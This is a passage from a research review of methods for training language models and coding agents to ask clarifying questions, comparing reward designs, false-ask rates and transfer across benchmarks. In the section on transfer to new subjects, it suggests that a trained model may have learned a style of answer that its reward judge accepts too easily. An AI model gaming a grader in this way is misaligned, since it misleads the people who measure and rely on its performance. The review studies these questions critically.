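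The same formula works for any request that someone can split into pieces. The researchers applied it to 4,680 real requests, which covered a much broader range of subjects than trivia or exam questions do. But in the collection those requests came from, only 1.5 percent asked the assistant to carry out a task, and most asked for advice or information.

### Information is not the same as value

An informative reply may be useless to the agent. *CLEAT* gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times.

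Suppose the flights arrive at 2 p.m. and 6 p.m., and the later one is cheaper. Half of the users have to arrive by 3 p.m., so they need the earlier flight. The other half are free until the evening and want the cheaper one. Each user also has a favorite among eight airlines, all equally likely and unrelated to the deadline. The agent scores 1 for booking the right flight for the user and 0 for booking the other.

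Learning which of n equally likely possibilities about the user is true gives an information gain of log n. The value of asking is the expected score after asking minus the expected score without asking.

| Question | Information gain | Expected score | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Which airline do you prefer? | log 8 = 2.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| When do you have to arrive? | log 2 = 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |

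The airline question reveals three times as much about the user as the deadline question, but both flights are on the same airline, so the agent still has to guess. If an interruption lowers the score by 0.1, asking about the airline lowers the expected score by 0.1 overall, while asking about the deadline raises it by 0.4. If 95 percent of users were free until the evening, the deadline question would still yield 0.20 units of information but add only 0.05 to the expected score, less than the 0.1 lost by interrupting. Even without the interruption penalty, a question can raise the expected score by at most the expected regret of acting at once, described in the first section.

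The rewards described so far score the airline question differently. InfoPO gives the question no credit if the agent books the same flight whatever the user replies. But if the agent responds by searching for the user's favorite airline, the question earns credit because the reply changed the agent's next action, even though the booking is no better. A checklist gives it as much credit as the deadline question if both items are on the list. Methods that score the whole conversation can reward it by chance, since half of the conversations that include it end with the right flight.

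*CLEAT* removes this last problem by measuring what a question adds. Its "residual query value" is

RQV(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far and z is the piece of information to ask about. Q is the expected result if the agent first asks about z, and V is the expected result if it proceeds. The value is residual because an agent that proceeds may still ask questions of its own accord.

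To estimate a question's value, the training program takes one conversation with one hidden goal and continues it five times: twice without an added question, twice with the question that looks most valuable, and once with another question. If both attempts with the chosen question succeed and one of the two without it does, the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A single estimate is very rough, with a standard deviation of 0.5 if every attempt has an even chance of success. A small network called the controller therefore learns from many such comparisons to predict a question's value. In use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent proceed. The agent also learns from the results of these attempts.

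The value of asking also depends on the agent. In one training conversation, the user replied that they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed, while the trained one used it to find a suitable itinerary. Training can also make a question unnecessary. When a user wanted a program to average the numbers in a file but didn't say which column, the untrained model assumed the first column, and the trained one wrote a program that lets the user choose. Because the value of asking changes as the agent is trained, *CLEAT* updates the controller throughout training. Scores were 1.3 to 6.7 points lower when the controller stayed fixed.

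*CLEAT* also tested whether value or estimated information gain is the better guide to which questions to try during training. Choosing by value gave better average results in all six settings. The margin was about 12 points in airline customer service but less than one point in retail, where it was smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing by information gain was slightly worse than choosing without guidance in two of the six. Every version rewarded the agent for task results, so the experiment tested how to choose which questions to try, not whether information gain works as a reward.

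A comparison with older methods is harder to interpret. Starting from the same small model, *CLEAT* chose correctly between asking and answering on 84 percent of the IN3 instructions, compared with 68 percent for CollabLLM and 66 percent for ACT, which did no better than the untrained model. But the comparison used fixed preference pairs for both older methods, so ACT was trained without the self-generated responses that had helped it most. *CLEAT* also had the advantage of a ready-made menu of questions.

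Residual query value has the same definition for every task, but measuring it takes a lot of work. It requires returning to the same point in a conversation, with the user's hidden goal unchanged, and trying again. This is easy with a simulated user but almost impossible with a real one.

### Charging for the user's effort

The value of a question also depends on how much effort it takes to answer, and most of these methods measure that effort crudely or not at all. *CLEAT* sets it to zero unless the benchmark specifies a value, and CollabLLM counts tokens. A short question can still take a lot of work to answer. "Which function returns the wrong date?" is about nine tokens, but a user who only noticed the problem in a report might need an hour to find out.

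Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, classify questions by the effort they demand. A question is low-effort if the full original request contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user thinks about it and can only say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to do further work, such as reading code. Their reward, called PPP, is a sum:

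reward = productivity + proactivity + personalization

Productivity is the score on the task. Proactivity adds 0.05 if all questions are low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Personalization adds 0.05 if the agent follows the simulated user's preferences about interaction, such as being asked questions only at the start, and subtracts a penalty for each violation.

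Suppose that an agent has to find the functions responsible for a bug and gets a task score of 0.6. If it asks one question that takes the user little effort to answer, a proactivity bonus raises its total to 0.65. If it also asks the user to track down the faulty function, the total falls to 0.1. Sun and colleagues limit totals to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts, so an agent that fails completely gets no further penalty for pestering the user, and good questions can't raise the total of one that succeeds completely.

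The penalties changed how the agent asked but had little effect on how well it did the task. In finding the functions behind vague bug reports, an agent trained only on the task score reached 57 percent, and one trained on all three rewards reached 56 percent. But the share of sessions that took little effort from the user was 42 percent with the task score alone and 76 percent with all three rewards. Sun and colleagues count a session as high-effort if the agent silently produces a wrong solution to a vague request, so an agent cannot avoid the penalty just by staying silent. Removing the personalization reward raised the share of low-effort sessions to 87 percent, which suggests that following the user's preferences competes to some extent with asking easy questions.

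A new task needs its own rules for judging effort. For bug reports, the rules separate what the report contains from what requires looking at the code. For research questions, they separate the user's preferences, which only the user knows, from facts that the agent should look up. The agent practices asking by calling a tool named `ask_user`, an interface that a model trained in ordinary chat would not have used.

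### What discourages needless questions

Rewarding a model for good questions doesn't necessarily stop it from asking when it already has the information it needs. Training methods differ in how they penalize needless questions and in what someone must supply to use them on a new kind of task.

| Method | Needed for a new task | What counts against a needless question |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Turns labeled "clarify" or "answer", and a check on the final answer | Pairs in which the question loses |
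| Zhang, Knox and Choi | All acceptable answers to each request | Ties go to the direct answer |
| CollabLLM | Goals for simulated users, and a task score | A charge for length |
| AskBench training | A list of missing items, and the correct answer | Nothing on complete requests |
| InfoPO | A source of replies, and a task score | No credit if the reply changes nothing |
| DialogGRPO | Complete requests split into pieces | A charge for each turn |
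| CLEAT | Repeated attempts from the same point, and a task score | The question has to beat proceeding |
| PPP | Rules for judging effort, and a task score | Charges for effort, and users who want no questions |

AskBench training has the clearest gap, because every practice request has something missing and answering in the first turn therefore always loses 2 points. This may be why Zhao and colleagues' model later asked questions about some of the clear instructions in IN3. The published formula also penalizes a model for answering before the last turn even when it has already obtained everything on the list. Redundant questions still remained rare, at 3 percent, on the AskBench requests with missing details.

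A less obvious gap in PPP is that it doesn't penalize the agent for asking about something already stated in a complete request. It treats a question as low-effort if the full request contains the answer, which is always true in this case. Only about one in thirteen training requests was complete. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that the trained agent asked mainly when requests were vague, perhaps because some of the simulated users objected to unnecessary questions.

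DialogGRPO's low false-ask rate probably comes from the example conversations, since simple imitation of the best conversations produced nearly the same rate. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute it instead to the comparison within groups, which they expect to suppress asking when every available question gains little. But if all the questions in a group earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero and an imitation weight of 1, which doesn't discourage any of them.

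## Does asking carry over to new subjects and new kinds of conversation?

A change of subject is the simplest kind of transfer to test, because researchers can keep the rest of the task the same. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on mathematics and medicine, then tested it on graduate-level science (GPQA) and reasoning puzzles (BBH). In the table, coverage means the model obtained every missing item before answering.

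| Test questions | Subject in the training data? | Coverage, before → after | Accuracy on shortened questions | Accuracy on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 34% → 83% | 42% → 73% | 76% → 78% |
| Medicine | Yes | 1% → 56% | 29% → 65% | 65% → 94% |
| Science (GPQA) | No | 15% → 84% | 9% → 46% | 31% → 50% |
| Puzzles (BBH) | No | 30% → 63% | 44% → 61% | 51% → 76% |

Coverage rose by an average of 52 points on subjects the model had practiced and 51 points on new ones, so by this measure the training worked about as well on both.

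The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The trained model's gain on shortened questions may not come from asking, because it also became more accurate on complete questions, where it had nothing to ask about. On the puzzles, it improved more on complete questions than on shortened ones. A second model, which Zhao and colleagues trained on questions with false premises, scored 78 percent on complete GPQA questions, up from 31 percent before training and above GPT-4.1's 70 percent. Practice at correcting premises seems unlikely to teach a small model that much science. The model may instead have learned a style of answer that the judge model accepts too easily, since the same judge assigned the rewards during training.

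The same judge determines coverage, so the coverage figures could also be too high. But when Zhao and colleagues scored the results with a different judge, the trained model still had a higher combined score than the untrained one (0.645 versus 0.424).

Zhao and colleagues achieved much of this improvement without training, by prompting the model to take an expert's perspective and ask for missing key information. Coverage across all four subjects rose from 21 to 50 percent with the prompt, compared with 68 percent after training. With the prompt, coverage rose from 15 to 56 percent on the science questions but did not change on mathematics. Every question in this test has something missing, so the results can't show whether the trained model recognizes when information is missing in new subjects.

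### A test with complete requests

In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, to check conversations with assistants that look up documents before answering. For each request, the model either outputs "CLEAR" or writes a clarifying question. The model was trained on roughly 3,500 examples covering Wikipedia topics, cloud software, finance and government, and tested on both clear and unclear requests in two new subjects, banking and telecommunications.

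In a typical ambiguous example, an assistant has just recommended two credit cards and the customer asks about the rewards of "this credit card". About half of the complete requests in the new subjects are ordinary clear questions. The rest look ambiguous but aren't, as when a user who has mentioned working in the Northeast division asks when the services of "this division" are available. The false-ask rates below combine both kinds of complete request.

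| Subject | Model | Ask rate | False-ask rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | Untrained | 25% | 21% | 4 |
| Original four | Trained | 85% | 5% | 80 |
| Banking | Untrained | 8% | 21% | −13 |
| Banking | Trained | 87% | 5% | 83 |
| Telecommunications | Untrained | 10% | 23% | −13 |
| Telecommunications | Trained | 83% | 6% | 77 |

The trained model was about as good at telling ambiguous requests from complete ones in the new subjects as in the old ones. Much larger models with detailed instructions did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol asked clarifying questions on 86 percent of the ambiguous banking requests, almost exactly as often as the small trained model, but also on 51 percent of the complete ones. In telecommunications, its rates were 83 and 46 percent.

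The content of the questions carried over slightly less well. When the trained model correctly asked, its question listed 88 percent of the right options in the original subjects, 84 percent in telecommunications and 79 percent in banking.

He and colleagues also made it harder for the model to succeed by spotting traces of artificial editing. They had a language model write questions that were all meant to be ambiguous, then read them and separated those that were ambiguous from those that the conversation resolved. Because the same model wrote both groups, its style doesn't reveal which questions are ambiguous. This precaution doesn't cover conversations that came with retrieved documents. For those, annotators wrote the ambiguous questions separately, and a program attached them to existing conversations. The trained model caught all 46 of these questions in the original subjects, so it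 may have relied on signs that they had been added.

The look-alike requests also mattered in training. Without them, the model's ask rate on the original subjects rose from 85 to 97 percent, but its false-ask rate on look-alikes rose from 13 to 65 percent. A test with only ordinary clear questions would have missed this problem, because discrimination measured against those questions rose from 83 to 95 points, while discrimination measured against look-alikes fell from 72 to 33. The trained model's results are therefore good evidence of near transfer for one kind of missing information, namely which of several things the user means.

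### Restraint or under-asking?

A model might also ask too rarely on new subjects. Li, Wu and Meng trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, where it learned to ask for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous questions and 26 percent of clear ones. They then gave it 500 questions from each of two trivia collections and let it either ask or answer. It asked on 5.6 percent of the questions from TriviaQA and 9.4 percent of those from NQ Open, which come from real Google searches. Li, Wu and Meng call this policy conservative and targeted.

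Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the questions are ambiguous. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) says that many questions in both collections have more than one interpretation, although researchers often assume otherwise. Min and colleagues built *AmbigQA* from NQ Open, and their annotators found several answers for 51 percent of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions.

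The model asked 47 times across the 500 questions. If about 51 percent of them, or 255, were ambiguous, its ask rate on ambiguous questions would be only 18 percent even if it never asked about a clear one. Its discrimination would then be 18 points, compared with 61 points on financial tables.

However, *AmbigQA* labels some questions as ambiguous even though an assistant could answer them without asking for clarification. For example, He and colleagues point to the question of who took control of the Italian government in 1922, which counts as ambiguous because "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" are both correct, but an assistant can just mention both. Min and colleagues designed their task so that the system would give every answer at once, each with a more precise version of the question, instead of prolonging the conversation. Two annotators working separately also agreed only moderately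 on the list of answers (an F1 of 61 percent).

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a question is ambiguous only if its answers conflict. After setting aside 321 questions whose answers change over time, its annotators changed 206 of the remaining 1,679 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, which lowered the ambiguous share by about 11 percentage points. If only 30 percent of the NQ Open questions deserved clarification, which is probably a low estimate, the model could have asked about at most 31 percent of those.

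So the model appears to ask too rarely, though the problem is less severe than the original labels suggest. Asking would often not have helped anyway, because learning which film or season a user means is no use if the model can't give the right date for any of them. When Li, Wu and Meng made it answer NQ Open questions directly, its answers scored 26 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones.

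Li, Wu and Meng didn't separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, so the figures also can't show whether the model asked about the right ones. They also didn't report how often the untrained model asks on these collections. On financial tables, the untrained model asked for clarification on between a third and two fifths of questions when given the choice, so training could even have made it ask less often on trivia questions.

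The paper gives three examples of the model's questions. In one, a user wanted to know who won the Oscar for best director "this month", and the model sensibly asked which year. In another, it asked which episode of a series the user meant. In the third, about a gangster due for release from Alcatraz in 1939, it seems to have repeated the user's question with "Do you mean" in front. Questions about the year or period were also common in the financial training data, so the model may have carried over a habit of asking about dates, but three examples are too few to tell.

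### From missing details to false premises

The tests so far have mostly kept the same kind of gap as in training. Zhao and colleagues also used mathematics problems from QuestBench, which other researchers had written with exactly one necessary value missing. After training, coverage rose from 38 to 84 percent and accuracy from 32 to 54 percent. Instructing the model to ask raised coverage only to 42 percent and didn't change accuracy. The published fractions fit a set of 206 problems, which is enough to rule out chance for differences this large. But the model also asked needless questions after it had the missing value in 9.7 percent of problems, up from 0.5 percent. Because the subject was familiar and every problem had a gap, these results are evidence only that the skill carries over to problems where someone else removed the information.

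A larger change is to move from questions with missing details to questions with false premises. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and asks why, then, it rarely causes low blood sugar. A good assistant explains that the premise describes a different class of drugs and checks whether the user means metformin. For these questions, coverage means that the model explicitly corrected every false claim before giving its final answer.

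Zhao and colleagues trained one model on questions with missing details and another on questions with false premises, then tested both models on both kinds. In the normal test, a model has two turns to ask questions before it must answer, and in a stricter version it has one.

| Training | Coverage of missing details, two turns | One turn | Coverage of false premises, two turns | One turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
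| None | 21% | 13% | 19% | 20% |
| Missing details | 68% | 50% | 64% | 51% |
| False premises | 81% | 42% | 89% | 78% |

Training on conversations with missing details helped with conversations containing false premises, and vice versa. Surprisingly, the model trained on false premises obtained missing details more often than the model trained to obtain them, partly because it asked more questions. It asked at least one needless question in 14 percent of the conversations with missing details, compared with 3 percent for the other model. When each model had only one turn for questions, the model trained on missing details obtained them more often.

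Transfer in the other direction also had a drawback. On medical questions with false premises, the model trained on missing details asked a needless question 51 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to check with the user before answering, but hadn't learned to tell when this kind of check was complete.

The effect was weaker when both the subject and the kind of gap changed. Training on missing details raised coverage from 6 to 43 percent on science questions with false premises, while the trained model reached 84 percent on science questions with missing details.

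These results are more encouraging than those in the first section, where detectors that read a model's internal activity often failed on a new kind of unanswerable question. But Zhao and colleagues changed little apart from the kind of gap. Both training sets came from the same mathematics and medical questions, the conversations had the same format, and the same judge scored them. Every test question also had a fault, so either model would have done well if it had learned to treat questions in this format as faulty.

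### From coding chats to questions about a passage

Even the form of a good answer may change in a new kind of conversation. From four results in such conversations, we can estimate at least roughly how well models distinguish requests that need a clarifying question from those that don't.

| Model and training | New test | Ask rate, before → after | False-ask rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
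| CollabLLM, coding chats | Abg-CoQA | 16.3% → 52.8% | 9.6% → 27.7% | 7 → 25 |
| AskBench model, exam questions | IN3 | 64.7% → 94.1% | 0% → 37.5% | 65 → 57 |
| DialogGRPO (Qwen), requests to an assistant | *AmbigQA* | 1.1% → 16.3% | after: about 8% | at most 1 → about 8 |
| DialogGRPO (Gemma), requests to an assistant | *AmbigQA* | 1.1% → 34.4% | after: about 20% | at most 1 → about 14 |

The ask rate rose every time, and so did the false-ask rate wherever the figures before training are precise enough to compare.

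Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to help simulated users with programming problems. They then tested it, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages in which annotators had marked the ambiguous questions. The ambiguity is usually about what a word refers to. For example, if a passage mentions two brothers and the user asks how old "he" is, the model should ask which brother the user means.

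The model's discrimination rose by about 18 points. Some of that rise would have occurred even if the model had only become more likely to ask in general. With its original sensitivity (a d′ of 0.32) and a threshold low enough to produce the new false-ask rate, it would have asked on about 39 percent of the ambiguous questions. It asked on 53 percent, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.66. The published rates are consistent with a set of 123 ambiguous questions. With so few, the rise in d′ is only about as large as its margin of error, though the rise in discrimination is more certain.

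By comparison, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 15 percent of the ambiguous questions and 4 percent of the clear ones, for a d′ of 0.69. So CollabLLM seems to have been about as good as GPT-4o at telling the two kinds of question apart, but with a much stronger tendency to ask.

A user would mostly notice extra questions from the trained model. Wu and colleagues' F1 scores imply that about 12 percent of the test questions were ambiguous. On 100 test questions, the original model would ask for clarification about 10 times and the trained model about 31 times. Around 24 of those 31 requests would concern questions that were already clear. That many might be acceptable when a wrong answer has serious consequences, but it's probably too many for questions about a short passage.

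On the training tasks, an instruction to ask led the untrained model to ask some unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues didn't test such an instruction on Abg-CoQA, so on those passages a good prompt might have worked as well as the training did.

### From an assistant's requests to trivia

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of an instruction directly, on their own benchmark, VagueBench. It starts from 250 complete requests that real users sent to a commercial assistant. A language model rewrites each request twice. The first rewrite makes the goal unclear but keeps the details, so "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The second also removes most of the details, leaving "Help me work on this article".

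Two annotators judged that at least 96 percent of the rewritten requests in a sample needed a clarifying question. But they saw the complete request next to the vague one, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only the first rewrite might well guess that the user wants a summary.

| Qwen3.5-27B with | Ask rate, goal unclear | Ask rate, goal and details unclear | False-ask rate | Discrimination |
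|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or instruction | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0 and 0 |
| An instruction | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | −4 and 4 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 2 and 6 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 76 and 79 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 83 and 86 |

Only training got the model to distinguish vague requests from complete ones. The mild instruction, which told the model that it may ask a question when it thinks one is necessary, did not. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that uses extra computation to choose questions while the model is in use, raised all the rates of asking further but still barely separated the two kinds of request.

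Zhang and colleagues then tested their trained models on the *AmbigQA* questions, and most of this ability disappeared. The Qwen model asked on 16.3 percent of the ambiguous questions, and a second model, Gemma3-27B, asked on 34.4 percent. Both figures are well above the 1.1 percent before training and the 5.1 percent for GPT-5.4 without special training. But discrimination was only about 8 points for Qwen and 14 for Gemma, compared with more than 80 for Qwen on VagueBench.

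Gemma and Qwen were about equally able to tell ambiguous trivia questions from clear ones on *AmbigQA*. Both have a d′ of about 0.4 when false-ask rates are estimated from the published F1 scores. The training seems to have transferred better to Gemma only because Gemma asked more readily. The two models had behaved almost alike on VagueBench, so the same training can leave two models with similar thresholds for asking on familiar requests and quite different ones on unfamiliar requests.

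The generous *AmbigQA* labels explain some of the drop. A trivia question also looks complete even when it has two answers, whereas "Help me work on this article" obviously lacks something, so the models' low d′ may partly reflect ambiguity that nobody could spot without looking things up. But the models weren't simply being careful, because they asked on perhaps 8 and 20 percent of the questions that annotators considered clear, more often than Qwen asked about complete requests on VagueBench.

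Zhang and colleagues also used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which an assistant has to gather details to complete tasks such as booking a hotel or a train. After training, Qwen's completion rate rose from 11.4 to 24.7 percent and Gemma's from 15.1 to 17.8 percent. GPT-5.4 completed 39.9 percent. Success also depends on searching and booking correctly, so these rates don't show how much of the improvement came from better questions. Qwen's gain is large enough to suggest that something useful carried over. Gemma improved much less, even though it had asked more than twice as often on *AmbigQA*, so readiness to ask was evidently not the most important factor here.

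### From exam questions to instructions for agents

The IN3 result is the only one of the four in which the model appears to have become worse at telling vague instructions from clear ones. Zhao and colleagues tested only whether the model asked about these instructions for agents, and did not have it carry out the tasks. Before training on exam questions, the model asked about 64.7 percent of the vague instructions and none of the clear ones. After training, it asked about 94.1 percent of the vague ones, but also about three of the eight clear ones.

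There are also few vague instructions. All the ask rates that Zhao and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 17, so the model asked on 16 of them after training, compared with 11 before. If the trained model had asked on 2 clear instructions instead of 3, its discrimination would have been 69 points, and training would appear to have helped. The margin of error on the change in discrimination is roughly 40 points either way.

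The rise in needless questions is probably real, however. In the stricter test, the same model asked on 4 of the 8 clear instructions. The model trained on false premises asked on 4 in the normal test and 3 in the strict one, while the untrained model asked on none in either. All the runs used the same eight instructions, so they aren't independent, but chance alone is unlikely to have moved them all in the same direction. The lack of complete questions in both models' training also suggests that the rise is real.

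On the stricter test, the untrained model asked about 14 of the 17 vague instructions instead of 11, and it still asked no needless questions. Its discrimination was 82 points, compared with 38 for the trained model. The trained model had little room left to improve on vague instructions, and its discrimination was lower because it asked needless questions about clear ones.

### Two cases of little transfer

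Zhao and colleagues also tested AskToAct, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to clarify requests before calling software tools. They ran it as an ordinary chat model with no tools. On exam questions with missing details, it obtained everything it needed 24 percent of the time, barely more than untrained Qwen's 21 percent. On the QuestBench mathematics problems, it scored 27 percent to Qwen's 38 percent. Qwen may not be the right baseline, since the comparison would need AskToAct's own starting model. But if the tool training had produced a general habit of asking for missing details, AskToAct would probably have asked for them more often in these simple conversations.

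CollabLLM is a clearer case because its starting model, Llama, is known. Zhang and colleagues tested the released version on VagueBench, where it asked clarifying questions on 3.2 percent of requests with an unclear goal and 4.4 percent of requests that were vague throughout. The original Llama asked on 0.8 and 1.2 percent. When they trained the same Llama model with DialogGRPO, it asked on 76.6 and 82.0 percent, so the model's size does not explain CollabLLM's low rates.

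This is hard to reconcile with the 53 percent that Wu and colleagues found on Abg-CoQA. The released version may have had different training from the one they tested. The two tests could also count questions differently. VagueBench counts a reply that attempts the task and ends with a question as an answer, so a model that drafts something and then invites corrections would score close to zero. CollabLLM's training, which rewarded lively exchanges as well as questions, may have encouraged such replies. When the goal was unclear, CollabLLM's first answers matched more of what users wanted than the original model's did (0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.50), so it may have become better at guessing the goal without becoming much more likely to ask about it.

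## Does it carry over to coding?

A coding agent can often look up what a request leaves out. It can search the repository, run the program and try to reproduce the fault, so it only needs to ask about the rest. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user removes a column from a table of time series and gets a baffling error, which said the program expected "time" but found "time". The agent reads the code and tries but fails to trigger the error, so it asks which operations led to it. The user explains that theyّ had added a second column to the list of required ones and then removed it from the table. The agent then writes a correct fix. The question was worth asking because no file in the repository records what the user typed. Asking where to find the code that removes columns would have wasted the user's time, since the agent could find it by searching.

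How much an agent should look up for itself depends on how well it can search. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user knows which files need changing and will say so if asked. When required to ask questions, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B asked for file locations in about 30 percent of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12 percent. Deepseek-v2 fixed 13 percent of bugs when it had the location and under 5 percent when it didn't, while Sonnet 4 fixed 67 percent with the location and 61 percent without it. The bugs differed between the groups, but the location probably helped Deepseek-v2 more because it was less able to find the files alone.

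The agents also differed in when and what they asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about the behavior the user wanted. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions could have been answered by reading the code. Deepseek-v2 also often asked for implementation details that someone reporting a bug might not know. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task on average and Sonnet 4 asked four, but the answers gave them about the same amount of information.

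Searching can also reveal a gap. Each task in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* has three to five hidden gaps, most of which become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, and about 11 percent when it had only the written request.

However, searching doesn't help an agent that has misread the request without noticing, because the wrong program may still run without errors. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. If A is 2 and B is 3, the first reading gives 25 and the second gives 7. Neither program produces the error messages that agents rely on heavily to correct themselves.

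### How agents behave without training for this

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether six models could tell vague bug reports from complete ones. They gave each agent either the original report or the shortened one, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully that it had all the necessary information, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success. The table gives the ask rate and false-ask rate in percent, with discrimination in brackets.

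| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 (48) | 58 / 10 (48) | 82 / 3 (79) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 (19) | 91 / 24 (67) | 90 / 36 (54) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 (3) | 10 / 2 (8) | 34 / 6 (28) |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 / 30 (39) | 17 / 8 (9) | 6 / 4 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 (−3) | 91 / 95 (−4) | 94 / 93 (1) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 (0) | 0 / 0 (0) | 0 / 0 (0) |

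Coding skill evidently doesn't come with good judgment about when to ask. Qwen 3 Coder repairs fully described bugs about as well as Sonnet 4, but it never asked a question under any of the instructions. Llama asked readily, but as often about complete bug reports as about vague ones.

The strong instruction made Sonnet 4 more willing to ask and better at judging when to ask. Its ask rate rose from 56 to 82 percent while its false-ask rate fell from 8 to 3 percent, whereas a lower threshold for asking would have raised both. Under the same instruction, Sonnet 3.5 asked more needless questions than it did under the moderate one, and Deepseek-v2 almost stopped asking. A prompt that works for one model may therefore make another worse.

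Two features of the test make these figures hard to apply to real work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code at length before asking would count as not having asked. The shortened reports are also easy to recognize by their length. When Sun and colleagues shortened the same reports in a similar way, the average fell from 194 words to 11. Such an obvious cue makes Sonnet 4's 79 points less impressive and Llama's failure more striking.

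In a separate experiment, the instructions required the models to ask questions. Sonnet 4 then fixed 89 percent as many bugs from vague reports as from complete ones. The same figure was about 80 percent for Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59 percent for Deepseek-v2 and 54 percent for Llama. So a capable agent can recover most of the loss from a vague report if it is made to ask.

### Small programs with missing details

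Two benchmarks use short, self-contained problems with no repository to search. For *ClarEval*, a language model rewrote each of 750 problems in three ways: removing the goal, removing constraints, and replacing precise terms with vague ones. For example, "Given a list of integers, return the sum of all even numbers" became "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." Li and colleagues instructed eleven agents to ask about anything unclear instead of guessing.

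All eleven did fairly well in their first reply, covering 77 to 87 percent of the points annotators considered essential to the user's intent. They differed much more in longer conversations with a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing technical details, Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93 percent, and CodeLlama-70B recovered 39 percent. Two other agents that run on GPT-5, Codex and Aider, recovered 75 and 40 percent, so the software around a model may matter as much here as the model itself.

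*ClarifyCodeBench* removes much less. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems and, for each detail, wrote a question that would recover it. At every turn, the model had to ask one question or deliver its program. A model that asked exactly what was needed would have asked 1.65 questions per problem on average.

| Model | Questions per problem | Solved, details deleted | Solved, complete | Share of success kept |
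|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

Most models asked too little by this standard, and they rarely asked about every missing detail. The best model asked the right question on 30 percent of the problems missing one detail, but no model asked both right questions on more than 8 percent of the problems missing two. When Sonnet 4.5 was allowed to reason at length before replying, it asked slightly fewer questions and solved 34.3 percent of the shortened problems, compared with 38.2 percent without the extra reasoning.

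Models that asked more questions did not do better on shortened problems relative to complete ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked five times as many questions as Sonnet 4.5, yet both solved 78 percent as many shortened problems as complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 must have filled many of the gaps correctly without asking. One possible reason, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the original problems are public and the models may have seen them in training.

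Another reason is that some of the deleted details could still be worked out from the remaining text. In one problem, a stack begins with 100 cards, and each of at most 100 operations adds or removes one. The annotators deleted the sentence stating that there is always a card to remove, but this follows from the starting number and the limit on operations. The model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the deletion. In another problem, the annotators deleted a worked example showing that the shortest palindrome beginning with ABC is ABCBA. The model's program would print ABCCBA, although the problem still asked for a shortest palindrome. Reading the problem more carefully would have served both models better than asking the user a question.

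In *ClarifyCodeBench*, it was therefore sometimes reasonable for models not to ask, and the scores probably exaggerate how much models under-ask. The agents in *ClarEval* may have looked better mainly because an instruction like "process them" is obviously incomplete. A missing rule about ties or boundaries in an otherwise normal problem is much harder to notice.

### Newer models and commercial coding tools

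*HiL-Bench* includes more recent models. Its makers checked that agents almost never solve these tasks without asking, and that the answers appear nowhere in the code. These are the results on its 150 software tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Gaps asked about | Questions that addressed a gap | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 43% | 32% |
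| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 27% | 15% |

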